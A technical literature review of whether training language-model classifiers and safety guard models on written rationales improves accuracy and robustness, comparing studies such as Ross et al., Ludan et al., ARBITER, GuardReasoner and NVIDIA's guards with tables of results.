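HANS is a natural language inference test set built to defeat shortcuts. Its hypotheses reuse words from the premise, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment often gets them wrong. Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, wrote an explanation for each of the 118 sentence templates behind HANS. They trained models on one to 16 examples per template, then tested them on familiar and new templates, with familiar and new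 vocabulary.

The system first wrote an explanation, then passed it to a classifier along with the two sentences. The explanations scored well on BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. With 16 examples per template and familiar vocabulary, BLEU was above 90 on familiar templates and could reach 60 on new ones. Yet the label-only classifier was more accurate in every condition, both in and out of distribution.

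The explanations contained errors in details that barely affect BLEU scores. When the vocabulary was new, 99% of the basic model's explanations mentioned people or places that appeared in neither sentence, compared with about 60% for a model first trained on e-SNLI. The explanations also often left out "we do not know", which appeared in the reference explanations only when the premise didn't imply the hypothesis.

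Accuracy rose sharply when Zhou and Tan gave the classifier the reference explanations at test time. They conclude that good explanations contain useful clues, which is true. But a phrase that occurs with only one label is almost the label itself, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning. The experiment does show that a judge that relies on its own rationale can be misled by errors in it, but not whether training on explanations would have helped a model that gave only a label.

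NILE, which Kumar and Talukdar introduced in 2020, also predicts labels from generated explanations. It writes an explanation for each possible label, then chooses a label. Hase and Bansal count it among methods that, in their view, had brought no sustained gains in accuracy.

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2022), Stacey, Belinkov and Rei did not train the model to write explanations. They used human explanations to train its attention, the internal weights that control how much each word contributes to its processing. According to the summary in Ross, Peters and Marasović's *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022), this improved accuracy both in and out of distribution. In Hase and Bansal's terms, the explanations served as a prior. This suggests that the explanations contained useful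 information, but that learning to write them was a poor way for these models to absorb it.

### More data, less benefit

Ross and colleagues ran the most thorough of the early tests of rationale training, with more than 700 training runs. They used six models from the BART, GPT-2 and T5 families, with 140 to 774 million parameters, and between 1,000 and 100,000 language inference examples. The models gave the label before the rationale, so any gain from rationales had to come from training.

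Their tests included a set of sentence pairs that people had edited to change the correct label, a "hard" subset of SNLI on which the usual shortcuts give wrong answers, and HANS. They also trained models on shuffled rationales. The results for BART-large with 1,000 training examples were as follows.

| Test set | Label-only accuracy | Change with rationales | Change with shuffled rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
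| Ordinary SNLI | 84.6% | +1.1 points | −0.6 |
| Edited pairs | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| Hard subset of SNLI | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| HANS | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |

The rationales helped and shuffled rationales hurt, except on HANS, where the model was close to guessing, so the content of the rationales mattered. But the gain was small and didn't extend to every model. With the same amount of data, rationale training lowered T5-large's accuracy on HANS by 1.1 points, while shuffled rationales raised it by 3.0.

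With more data, the benefit tended to disappear or reverse. For every model except BART-large, rationale training on the larger datasets worsened some measures of robustness, including accuracy on the hard subset. Within each model family, the larger model generally gained more or lost less. Results on a second task, multiple-choice commonsense questions, were more mixed and depended partly on the kind of rationale. For BART-large, rationales explaining why the right answer was right raised accuracy by 2.2 points, while those explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1.

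Ross and colleagues don't establish why more data reversed the effect. One plausible explanation is that a large dataset contains many examples that contradict each shortcut. The labels would then rule out most of the wrong rules, and learning to write rationales would only compete with learning to classify.

### When the shortcut is perfect

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, got a much more favourable result by removing those contradicting examples. They deliberately recreated the weapons problem by selecting 1,000 training items in which an irrelevant cue, such as the length of the text or the tense of its first verb, perfectly predicted the label. The test items had no such pattern. The main model, GPT-3 Davinci (175 billion parameters), wrote the explanation before the label.

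On e-SNLI, the accuracy of models trained only on labels fell from 91.6% with ordinary training data to an average of 71.4% when the data contained planted cues. With explanations, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 84.4%. Explanations therefore lowered accuracy by 2.4 points with ordinary data and raised it by 13 points with the cues. On CREAK, a set of factual claims to verify, explanations raised accuracy by about ten points with the cues.

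Ludan and colleagues also varied how closely one cue matched the labels in e-SNLI, and found that explanations helped only when the correlation was above 0.8. This partly reconciles their results with those of Ross and colleagues, whose training data contained natural, imperfect shortcuts. The two studies also differed in the effect of more data. In Ludan and colleagues' tests on two datasets with two of the perfect cues, label-only training was one point ahead with 1,000 examples, but explanations were 8.4 points ahead with 4,000. Every additional example repeated the same misleading pattern. The studies also differ in model size and in whether the explanation comes before the label, so the strength of the shortcut may not fully explain their different results.

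Two further experiments help to explain the gain. In the first, Ludan and colleagues trained the model on shuffled explanations. These irrelevant explanations still raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points across CREAK and e-SNLI, compared with 10.3 for the correct ones, so more than a quarter of the benefit did not depend on relevance. Ludan and colleagues speculate that any explanation may distract the model from the cue.

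In the second, GPT-3 wrote the explanations itself, given ten human-written examples and the correct labels. Training on these explanations added 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human ones, so most of the benefit didn't depend on facts from a more knowledgeable teacher. The model could already produce the relevant reasons but didn't use them when it trained on labels alone. This is the best available answer to the objection that a pretrained model has nothing to learn from explanations.

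### Offensive posts

One of the four datasets that Ludan and colleagues used, SBIC, consists of social media posts labelled as offensive or not offensive. Its task is the closest to safety judging in these early experiments. In the paper's example, the training data linked usernames with offensiveness. GPT-3 trained on labels alone labelled a harmless post offensive when it mentioned a username and looked forward to a new *Planet of the Apes* film. The version trained with explanations labelled the post not offensive.

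The overall results on SBIC were much weaker than this example suggests.

| Cue planted in the training data | Label-only accuracy | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 75.0% |
| Length of the post | 50.4% | 53.4% |
| Present tense | 78.6% | 77.4% |
| Membership of a cluster of similar texts | 70.6% | 71.8% |
| Plural noun | 74.0% | 80.6% |

Ludan and colleagues emphasise that explanations reduced the average fall in accuracy by 6.5 points. But four of those points arise because the explanation-trained model started lower, so it was only about 2.5 points more accurate under the cues. When post length was the cue, both models did little better than random guessing. Each score comes from 500 test posts, so chance could easily explain differences of one to three points.

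The smaller models benefited even less. The next table gives their accuracy on SBIC, averaged over the planted cues.

| Model | Parameters | Label-only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 110 million | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| T5-base | 220 million | 67.0% | 61.9% |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3 Ada | 2.7 billion | 62.8% | 62.9% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 6.7 billion | 63.9% | 65.6% |
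| GPT-3 Curie | 13 billion | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 67.9% | 70.4% |

Explanations clearly hurt the two smallest models and made little difference to the next four. Ludan and colleagues suggest that small models write poor explanations, and that learning to write them takes capacity away from learning the label. They also found that explanations help most when the label-only model relies heavily on the cue. That reliance was weaker on SBIC than on CREAK or e-SNLI.

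SBIC also tests only part of what a safety judge needs. The training and test posts came from the same collection, and the researchers changed the irrelevant cues but didn't hold back any kind of offence from training. A judge could pass this test and still miss an insult aimed at a group that never appeared in its training data.

### Which findings still apply

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) found the same effect on shortcuts. It tested a method of training with reasons on three datasets with strong spurious features. On clean test items, the method beat both training without explanations and an alternative way of using them, on all three datasets and at different training-set sizes. Like Ludan and colleagues' experiments, this is evidence about data in which a misleading feature is strongly tied to the label.

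Some of the early failures probably don't apply to current judges. Camburu and colleagues' models wrote mostly wrong explanations, and the models in Zhou and Tan's experiment invented people and places. Guard models are now built on far better language models, so their rationales should do less damage to the verdicts that follow. Parameter counts from 2023 are also a poor guide to explanation quality, because a current model with 4 billion parameters may write better explanations than GPT-3 Curie did with 13 billion.

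The weak results with plentiful data are harder to dismiss, because Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner on more examples than Ross and colleagues used even in their largest setting. Better base models also strengthen the objection that the judge already has the information a rationale would provide.

However, safety data can contain very strong shortcuts, like those Fomin found, and Ludan and colleagues' results suggest that rationales help most when shortcuts are strong. A developer can check cheaply for shortcuts before paying for rationales, by testing whether a simple classifier can predict the labels from features that should be irrelevant, such as a message's length or source.

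## Writing the rationales and training on them

A developer who finds strong shortcuts in the labels and wants to counter them with rationales first needs someone to write the rationales. The developer then has to decide whether the rationale goes before or after the verdict, and how much each counts in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. In experiments on guard models, this weighting has determined whether rationales helped or hurt.

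### A teacher that sees the label

Camburu and colleagues had crowd workers write rationales, but few developers of guard models pay for this. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) considered human rationales too expensive and had a language model write them instead.

Developers usually show a teacher model the correct label and ask for the reasoning, as they did for GuardReasoner and NVIDIA's reasoning guards. This gives every item a rationale, and the rationales look good. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, had two annotators score rationales produced with several versions of a teacher's prompt. Showing the teacher the label raised the scores considerably, probably because the teacher no longer had to work out the answer before explaining it. Wrong labels led to redundant and incoherent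 rationales, so before generating rationales, Shi and colleagues had three commercial models vote on each label and sent the disagreements to human reviewers.

A well-written rationale can still be a poor guide to deciding whether a request is harmful. Suppose a teacher model is given the question "How long can a person go without sleep?" and a label to justify. If the label is "harmful", it can write that the answer would help someone torture a captive. If the label is "harmless", it can write that this is a common question about health. Neither rationale explains how to choose between the two readings.

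This happens because the teacher is given the verdict before it writes the rationale. It draws the rationale from $p(r \mid x, y)$, the probability of a rationale $r$ given the message $x$ and the verdict $y$. The judge learns from these rationales to justify a known verdict, but in use it has to write from $p(r \mid x)$ and reach the verdict itself.

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a visible answer steers the writing. Peng and colleagues compared a model's uncertainty about each next word with and without the answer in view. A larger difference means the answer is determining more of the text. They then tried telling the teacher not to reveal the answer until the end. On their rescaled measures, overlap with the wording of the answer fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, but steering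 rose from 47.5 to 52.5. They suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it.

An outline worked better. The teacher first lists abstract steps, such as planning, retrieving a fact and drawing an inference, and then fills them in. This lowered the overlap to 30.3 and the steering to 33.3. The experiments used general chat requests with long answers, so the numbers may differ for one-word verdicts.

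### Does seeing the label do any harm?

In a controlled mathematics experiment, a model scored much lower when it was trained on solutions written with the answer in view. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had an 8-billion-parameter model solve the same 935 problems twice, once seeing only the problem and once also seeing the answer and being asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only solutions with the correct final answer and trained one copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1% on a standard test, and the other scored 78.9%.

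A check for correct answers can't detect this problem, because every solution in both sets passes it. But when the model could see the answer, 47.4% of its solutions stated it within the first fifth of the text, compared with 26.6% otherwise. Training only on the early-answer solutions gave a score of 64.2%, and training on the rest gave 86.2%, so dropping the early ones partly fixes the problem. Changing the instruction worked better, because most of the harm came from asking the model to argue towards the answer. When the model could still see the answer but was asked to derive it first, the score was 90.7%, and with more neutral instructions it was about 94%.

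It isn't clear that safety judges suffer the same penalty. Lee and colleagues found none on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, which resemble a judge's task in that a verdict is also a choice between a few options. But their models had trained on solutions to maths problems, not on arguments for a known option, as a judge would. Peng and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 58.1% to 49.5% after training on rationales written with the answer in view. Their comparison was with a model that had no such training, so the fall may have come from fine-tuning in general.

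Developers can at least filter out label leakage, meaning wording that gives the label away. A text search can find the crudest leaks, such as "as the label indicates". *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) goes further. Its prompt shows the teacher the correct answer to a yes-or-no question but forbids "yes", "no", "true", "false" and their synonyms in the explanation. Judging by Peng and colleagues' results, such a ban may hide the label without reducing its influence. No filter can remove the label completely, because a good reason for calling a message harmful will always suggest that it is harmful.

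### Teachers without the label, and judges that teach themselves

The alternative is to hide the label, let the teacher reach its own verdict, and discard rationales that end in the wrong one. This works less well for safety than for mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom produces the right number. A safety judge has only two possible verdicts, so a teacher that guesses is right half the time, and those rationales pass the filter.

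The filter also removes the hardest items. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which studied training models to respond safely rather than to judge, found that keeping only the safe responses a model gave unprompted favoured the requests it already handled well. Lee and colleagues tried to recover failed problems by showing the model the answer only for those, but performance still fell by 4.0 points. For such items, a developer can train on the label without a rationale, as Islam and Surdeanu did.

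The teacher doesn't have to be huge. Hsieh and colleagues compared rationales from a 540-billion-parameter model with those from a 20-billion-parameter one. On ANLI, a difficult natural language inference dataset, a small student scored 43.6% without rationales, 48.2% with the smaller teacher's and 49.6% with the larger teacher's. On maths word problems, however, the smaller teacher's rationales gave little of the improvement that the larger teacher's did. *BRIDGE* (Le, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) uses an expensive teacher to write rationales for only 3–5% of the data. A mid-sized model learns from these and writes the rest.

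The judge's own base model can also write the rationales. This is cheap, and it means that any gain can't come from a larger teacher's knowledge. It worked for Ludan and colleagues, although their GPT-3 was given the labels. A base model that isn't given them will sometimes argue for the wrong verdict, and the training method then has to handle a rationale that contradicts its label.

### Before the label, after it, or separately

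The loss for a training item is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target text. That text depends on where the rationale is placed.

| Training format | Loss for one item | When the verdict arrives in use |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | $-\log p(y \mid x)$ | At once |
| Rationale, then label | $-\log p(r \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, r)$ | After a written rationale |
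| Label, then rationale | $-\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(r \mid x, y)$ | At once |
| Two separate tasks | $-\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(r \mid x)$ | At once |

When the rationale comes before the verdict, the first term of the loss trains the judge to write the teacher's rationale, and the second trains it to predict the verdict once it has that rationale. Neither trains it to predict the verdict from the message alone. The second task is easy if the teacher was arguing for a known label, so the judge has to learn the hard part of the decision through the first. In use, it may in effect decide on a verdict as it writes the opening words of its own rationale.

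When the label comes first, the verdict term in the loss is the same as in label-only training, so the rationale can affect verdicts only through the weights that both outputs share. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), which includes a safety detector trained with rationales, explains when this helps. The rationale loss improves the verdict if the changes it makes to the shared weights also reduce the verdict loss. For example, learning to write "asks how to injure a flatmate" might strengthen an internal signal for intent to injure, which the verdict could then use. If the two losses push the weights in different directions, training on the rationale interferes with learning the verdict.

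Hsieh and colleagues made predicting the label and writing the rationale separate tasks. A short tag on the input marks which task the model should do, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the rationales count in training. They trained a 220-million-parameter model on four datasets, with rationales from the 540-billion-parameter teacher.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | Commonsense questions | Maths word problems |
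|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Rationale, then label | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Two separate tasks | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |

The rationales were the same in both formats, but only separate tasks gave a gain on every dataset. On e-SNLI, the separate-task model also beat a label-only model trained on the full training set while using only 12.5% of it. On the other three datasets, it did so with 20% to 75% less data. This fits the theory that rationales reduce the number of examples a learner needs. But all the test items came from the same datasets as the training items, so the results don't show whether rationales help with new kinds of input.

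### Scrambled rationales

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, asked what a small model learns from a rationale. They trained three models of up to about 2 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with rationales from a 7-billion-parameter teacher that saw the answers. In some runs they scrambled the word order within each rationale. Each scrambled rationale still contained the right words for its question, unlike a rationale swapped in from another item. The table gives accuracy on CommonsenseQA, where guessing would score 20%.

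| Training | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 63.1% | 67.8% | 68.5% |
| Rationale, then label | 67.2% | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| Label, then rationale | 70.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Scrambled rationale, then label | 34.6% | 19.4% | 25.8% |
| Label, then scrambled rationale | 69.6% | 72.2% | 71.1% |

Putting rationales after the label worked better than putting them before it for every model on all three datasets in the study. Scrambling the rationales lowered accuracy by at most three points when they came after the label, but lowered it severely when they came before.

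A model trained to write a scrambled rationale before the label has to produce disordered words and then base its answer on them. That would handicap any model, so the collapse is less informative than the finding that word order hardly mattered when the rationale came after the label. A scrambled rationale contains no argument, so the models that gave the label first can't have gained by learning the steps of one.

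The choice of words did matter. Wadhwa and colleagues cut each rationale from an average of 36 tokens to the 15 that most influenced a model's answer, and the benefit remained. When they instead used 15 words that were merely similar in meaning to the answer, accuracy fell to about the level of training on labels alone. Words that people picked out as important also helped, but less. On one dataset, GPT-2 scored 59.1% with labels only, 67.1% with words chosen by people and 71.3% with words chosen automatically.

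So the model probably learned from the rationale which features of the question go with the answer, rather than learning the reasoning. That would still help a safety judge. In the weapons example, the judge needs to learn that intent to injure matters, and the words "injure" and "flatmate" may convey this in any order. But the evidence comes from small models answering commonsense questions, with no test on a new kind of data.

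Safety judges have not been studied as closely. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of classifiers for unsafe prompts, describes the best placement for the rationale as unsettled. It calls for comparing rationales placed after the label with two controls: a sentence of equal length with no content, and a rationale taken from another item. It reports no earlier safety classifier trained to give its reason after the verdict, but *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) had already presented one, a guard model that outputs a risk category and then an explanation. Its developers argue that this order steers the model towards decisions it can justify. That may be so, but during training the explanation follows the correct label, not the model's own choice, so nothing directly penalises a choice the model couldn't justify. *Protect* (2025) describes training a guard in four formats: the label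 alone, reasoning before it, an explanation after it, and both.

### Why a long rationale can drown the label

Shi and colleagues' results conflict with those of Wadhwa and colleagues. Shi's team trained Chinese language models on text classification and similar tasks, which are closer to safety judging than commonsense questions are. Adding a rationale before or after the label lowered accuracy. The table shows their scores averaged over five tasks.

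| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then rationale | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Separate tasks, one shared average | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Separate tasks, separate averages | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

The last two rows use the same labels and rationales and differ in how they average the loss. Standard fine-tuning averages over every token in the desired output. Suppose a rationale has 300 tokens, as NVIDIA's did on average, and a label has three. With $\ell_i$ as the loss on token $i$, the total is

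$$L = \frac{1}{303}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{rationale}} \ell_i + \sum_{i \in \text{label}} \ell_i\right)$$

The label contributes 3 of 303 terms, or about 1%. Training can reduce this loss substantially by improving the judge's phrasing, and hardly at all by improving its verdicts. Averaging each part separately removes the dependence on length:

$$L = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i \in \text{rationale}} \ell_i + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i \in \text{label}} \ell_i$$

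Now the label and the rationale count equally. When Shi and colleagues varied the balance, equal weights worked best.

Other papers use similar solutions. *Balanced Thinking* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, weights the reasoning and the answer separately and changes the balance during training. *GuardianBench* (2026), which studies AI systems that act in physical scenes, adds a loss on the odds of "safe" against "unsafe" where the verdict appears. *CLSGen* (2026) attaches a small classifier that uses the model's internal state at the end of the input, before the model writes any explanation. This protects the label's share of training, but the classifier and the written explanation could support different verdicts.

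### ARBITER

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* combines separate averaging with rationales that the judge's own base model wrote without seeing the label. The resulting guard model, ARBITER, has 8 billion parameters and judges users' requests. To produce the training data, the base model works through three steps:

1. It writes the strongest case that the request is safe, in at most 24 tokens.
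2. Without looking at that case, it writes the strongest case that the request is unsafe, again in at most 24 tokens.
3. It reads both cases in random order and writes a deliberation of up to 40 tokens on which one the request supports better.

For the question about sleep, the safe case might be that the person asking is curious about health, and the unsafe case that they plan to keep someone awake. One point in the deliberation could then be that the question mentions no victim.

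The researchers then add the correct verdict as a word naming the winning case, followed by a structured answer with the label and, for unsafe requests, the exact phrases that make them unsafe. The base model learns to produce the whole sequence, and in use it writes every part in the same order.

The training loss has six components:

$$L = \lambda_r L_r + \lambda_w L_w + \lambda_y L_y + \lambda_e L_e + \lambda_{\text{syn}} L_{\text{syn}} + \lambda_a L_a$$

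Each of the first five components is an average over the tokens in one part of the text: the reasoning ($L_r$), the winner ($L_w$), the label ($L_y$), the evidence phrases ($L_e$) or the fixed formatting ($L_{\text{syn}}$). The label and the evidence phrases each have a weight of 1, the winner 0.5, and the reasoning and formatting 0.1 each. The sixth component, $L_a$, has a weight of 0.2. It mainly pulls the model's internal representation of the deliberation towards that of the correct case, because the base model sometimes argued for the wrong case.

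The exact weights made little difference. On held-out data from Aegis 2.0, F1 was 0.879 with the chosen weights and 0.881 with all of them set to 1. The researchers therefore attribute the benefit of the loss mostly to the separate averaging.

Even after training, ARBITER's reasoning didn't always match its verdicts. Two annotators read its output for 200 requests and found that the deliberation supported the final label in about 85% of cases and the opposite label in the rest.

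### What the ablation found

An ablation removes or replaces parts of a method to see which matter. This one compared five versions of the judge, each trained on one dataset and tested on all three. "Ordinary" reasoning means a single line of thought without the two opposing cases. The scores are F1 on unsafe requests.

| Trained on → tested on | No reasoning, standard loss | Ordinary reasoning, standard loss | Ordinary reasoning, separate averages | Two cases, standard loss | ARBITER |
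|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 → WildGuardMix | 0.828 | 0.798 | 0.833 | 0.816 | 0.844 |
| Aegis 2.0 → ToxicChat | 0.715 | 0.587 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.719 |
| WildGuardMix → Aegis 2.0 | 0.817 | 0.810 | 0.818 | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| WildGuardMix → ToxicChat | 0.719 | 0.674 | 0.659 | 0.499 | 0.688 |
| ToxicChat → Aegis 2.0 | 0.737 | 0.470 | 0.758 | 0.716 | 0.801 |
| ToxicChat → WildGuardMix | 0.703 | 0.701 | 0.735 | 0.760 | 0.739 |
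| **Average, new dataset** | 0.753 | 0.673 | 0.751 | 0.713 | 0.768 |
| Aegis 2.0 → Aegis 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.868 | 0.778 | 0.871 |
| WildGuardMix → WildGuardMix | 0.880 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.840 | 0.889 |
| ToxicChat → ToxicChat | 0.813 | 0.526 | 0.833 | 0.708 | 0.822 |
| **Average, same dataset** | 0.844 | 0.745 | 0.864 | 0.775 | 0.860 |

With the standard loss, ordinary reasoning scored below no reasoning in all nine tests, six on a new dataset and three on the same dataset, by margins from almost nothing to 0.29. A developer who put rationales before the labels and fine-tuned in the usual way would have made the judge worse. Separate averaging eliminated these drops, but on new datasets ordinary reasoning still only matched the judge without reasoning.

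ARBITER beat the judge without reasoning in five of the six tests on new datasets. Two of those wins were by only 0.002 and 0.003, and ARBITER's scores in those tests had standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.003 between training runs. The ablation seems to use single runs. Replacing ARBITER's scores in the table with its averages over three runs reduces its mean lead on new datasets from about 0.015 to 0.010. ARBITER also picked out the unsafe phrases better in all six comparisons on new datasets, though one was practically a tie.

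The average lead was about the same on new datasets (0.015) as on familiar ones (0.017). If rationales taught a rule that carries over to unfamiliar data, the lead should have been larger on the new datasets. The new datasets also differ only in source, which is a weak form of novelty. The ablation reports F1 without matching false positive rates. After training on WildGuardMix, ARBITER flagged 38% of the harmless requests in Aegis 2.0.

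The largest gap in the ablation is that it didn't test a judge trained without reasoning but with separate loss averages. The judge without reasoning still wrote evidence phrases and formatting around its label, so the standard loss also diluted the label's weight, though less severely. Separate averaging might have raised that judge's score by as much as ARBITER's lead, so the ablation can't show that the rationales alone caused the gain.

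A further test, which removed single components from ARBITER's loss, adds to the doubt. Without the component that pulls the deliberation towards the correct case, the average F1 on new datasets was 0.753, the same as for the judge with no reasoning. The two opposing cases and the separate averages were therefore not enough to produce ARBITER's lead, which depended on an extra training signal from the labels.

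### A comparison that protects the label

Shi and colleagues come closest to running the missing arm. Their best method keeps the same average label loss as label-only training and adds the rationale loss to it, so dilution of the label loss can't explain a difference between the two methods.

They also tested the model on new tasks by withholding one type of task, training on all the others and having the model give only its answer. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

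| Withheld task | Before training | Label only | Labels and rationales, separate averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 72.2 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| Stance detection | 71.5 | 87.0 | 89.4 |
| Chinese linguistics | 37.0 | 52.4 | 53.2 |
| Reading with common sense | 67.3 | 72.6 | 73.1 |

Rationales added 1.1 points on average on four tasks withheld from training, but only 0.3 when those tasks were in the training data. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, they added about 8 points on withheld tasks and 4 on familiar ones. Larger gains on withheld tasks are expected if rationales teach something general, but ARBITER's results don't have this pattern.

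The evidence for larger models is still limited. Each result on a withheld task comes from one training run, and at 7 billion parameters three of the four gains are below one point. The rationale-trained models also processed far more text, and Shi and colleagues did not include a control with equal computation or one with rationales swapped between items. Detecting someone's stance on a topic also differs from recognising an unfamiliar harm. But the design would be easy to adapt to safety judges by withholding a category of harm instead of a task and using the same label loss for judges trained with and without rationales.

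## Guard models trained with and without rationales on the same data

GuardReasoner reports one of the largest gains from rationales, but it compares its judge with weak label-only baselines. Gains were smaller in experiments with stronger baselines and appeared mostly on data from new sources.

### GuardReasoner and its baselines

Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner in two stages. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on the 127,000 examples with GPT-4o's rationales. For each exchange, the judge learned to write a rationale and then three labels: whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the chatbot refused.

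The second stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers to the same input. Liu and colleagues had the fine-tuned judge assess each training item several times and kept the items it got right only some of the time. They then trained it to prefer a correct answer, with its rationale, over an incorrect one. Items the judge usually got wrong counted for up to 20% more in this training.

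These are the F1 scores of the 8-billion-parameter version on each task.

| Training | Harmful requests | Harmful replies | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from WildGuardMix | 74.3 | 74.7 | 87.7 | 78.9 |
| Labels from four datasets | 66.1 | 79.8 | 56.6 | 67.5 |
| Labels and rationales, four datasets | 80.4 | 80.0 | 89.6 | 83.3 |
| The same, then preference training | 81.1 | 81.0 | 90.1 | 84.0 |

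With the same four training datasets, rationales raised the average score by 15.9 points. But the label-only judge's low scores look more like a fault in training or scoring than a limit of label-only judges. Adding three datasets to WildGuardMix cut its score on refusals from 87.7 to 56.6, and it did worse overall than a 1-billion-parameter judge trained in the same way. Liu and colleagues don't explain these results. On harmful replies, where the label-only judge did well, rationales added only 0.3 points.

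WildGuard, a published label-only judge with 7 billion parameters, is a better comparison. It averaged 82.0 on the same tests, so GuardReasoner led it by 1.4 points after the first stage and by about two after both. Even this lead may not come from rationales, because WildGuard has a different base model and its developers trained it on WildGuardMix alone.

GuardReasoner's largest leads over WildGuard were on ToxicChat (8.0 points), SafeRLHF (5.8) and BeaverTails (3.2). Its training data included ToxicChat and BeaverTails, and SafeRLHF comes from the same group as BeaverTails and is also a collection of labelled questions and answers. GuardReasoner did not lead on any of six other tests from sources that neither judge trained on. These include HarmBench, which was built to test whether models refuse harmful requests, and SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 requests about critical risks.

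| Test | WildGuard | GuardReasoner 8B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 72.1 | 72.0 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench requests | 98.9 | 91.9 |
| HarmBench replies | 86.3 | 85.5 |
| XSTest replies | 94.7 | 94.3 |
| XSTest refusals | 94.7 | 93.7 |

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that the extra data mattered. They trained the judge on several combinations of datasets, and based on the sample counts, each smaller run appears to have left out one dataset. Without BeaverTails, the 8-billion-parameter judge's score on requests fell from 80.4 to 77.8, just below WildGuard's 78.0, even though the remaining training data still included rationales.

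Liu and colleagues give a single example as direct evidence that GuardReasoner recognises new categories of harm. The example comes from the Aegis test set, and GuardReasoner's training data included the Aegis training set.

### The same examples without the rationales

Na repeated the comparison on GuardReasoner's 127,000 examples, removing only the rationales for the label-only judge. With Llama-3.2-1B as the base model, average F1 over three training runs was 81.35 with rationales and 81.42 without. Liu and colleagues had reported 74.7 for their label-only judge with the same base model and nearly the same data, so most of the gap they found at this size disappears when the label-only judge is trained well.

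With T5-base, an older 220-million-parameter model, rationales lowered F1 from 80.0 to 73.0. Na gives this result less weight because models of this type may be prone to errors when they generate a verdict after a long text. The finished GuardReasoner-1B, which had three passes through the data plus preference training, scored 82.05 in Na's tests, 0.63 points above a label-only judge trained for one pass.

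Rationales could still help on unfamiliar data without raising these averages much. Test sets that share a source with the training data account for about 70% of the weight in the overall score. If rationales added two points on the remaining tests and nothing elsewhere, the average would rise by only 0.6 points.

### NVIDIA's results, test by test

Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA found that training with rationales produced a small gain on average, made up of large gains and losses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on WildGuardMix, once with labels only and once with DeepSeek-R1's rationales before the labels. They read 100 of the rationales and found repetition, overthinking and mentions of the correct label, so they filtered and regenerated the rationales in several rounds.

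The table also gives scores for the dual-mode judge, which had rationales for only half of its training items and can judge with or without writing a rationale. JailbreakBench tests judges on replies to requests designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

| Test set | Label-only | Rationales | Dual mode, verdict only | Dual mode, rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix requests | 0.885 | 0.882 | 0.880 | 0.878 |
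| WildGuardMix replies | 0.771 | 0.785 | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| Aegis 2.0 requests | 0.842 | 0.838 | 0.832 | 0.839 |
| Aegis 2.0 replies | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.812 | 0.757 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.724 | 0.793 | 0.796 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.744 | 0.746 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| XSTest replies | 0.879 | 0.938 | 0.925 | 0.943 |
| JailbreakBench replies | 0.861 | 0.850 | 0.873 | 0.896 |
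| **Average** | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.847 | 0.846 |

Training on rationales raised the average score across the nine test sets by 0.009, and the whole gain came from OpenAI Moderation and XSTest. On the other seven, the average fell from 0.841 to 0.834. The overall gain is also less than twice the standard deviation of overall scores between training runs, which was 0.005 when Sreedhar and colleagues trained rationale judges on four different samples of 5,000 examples.

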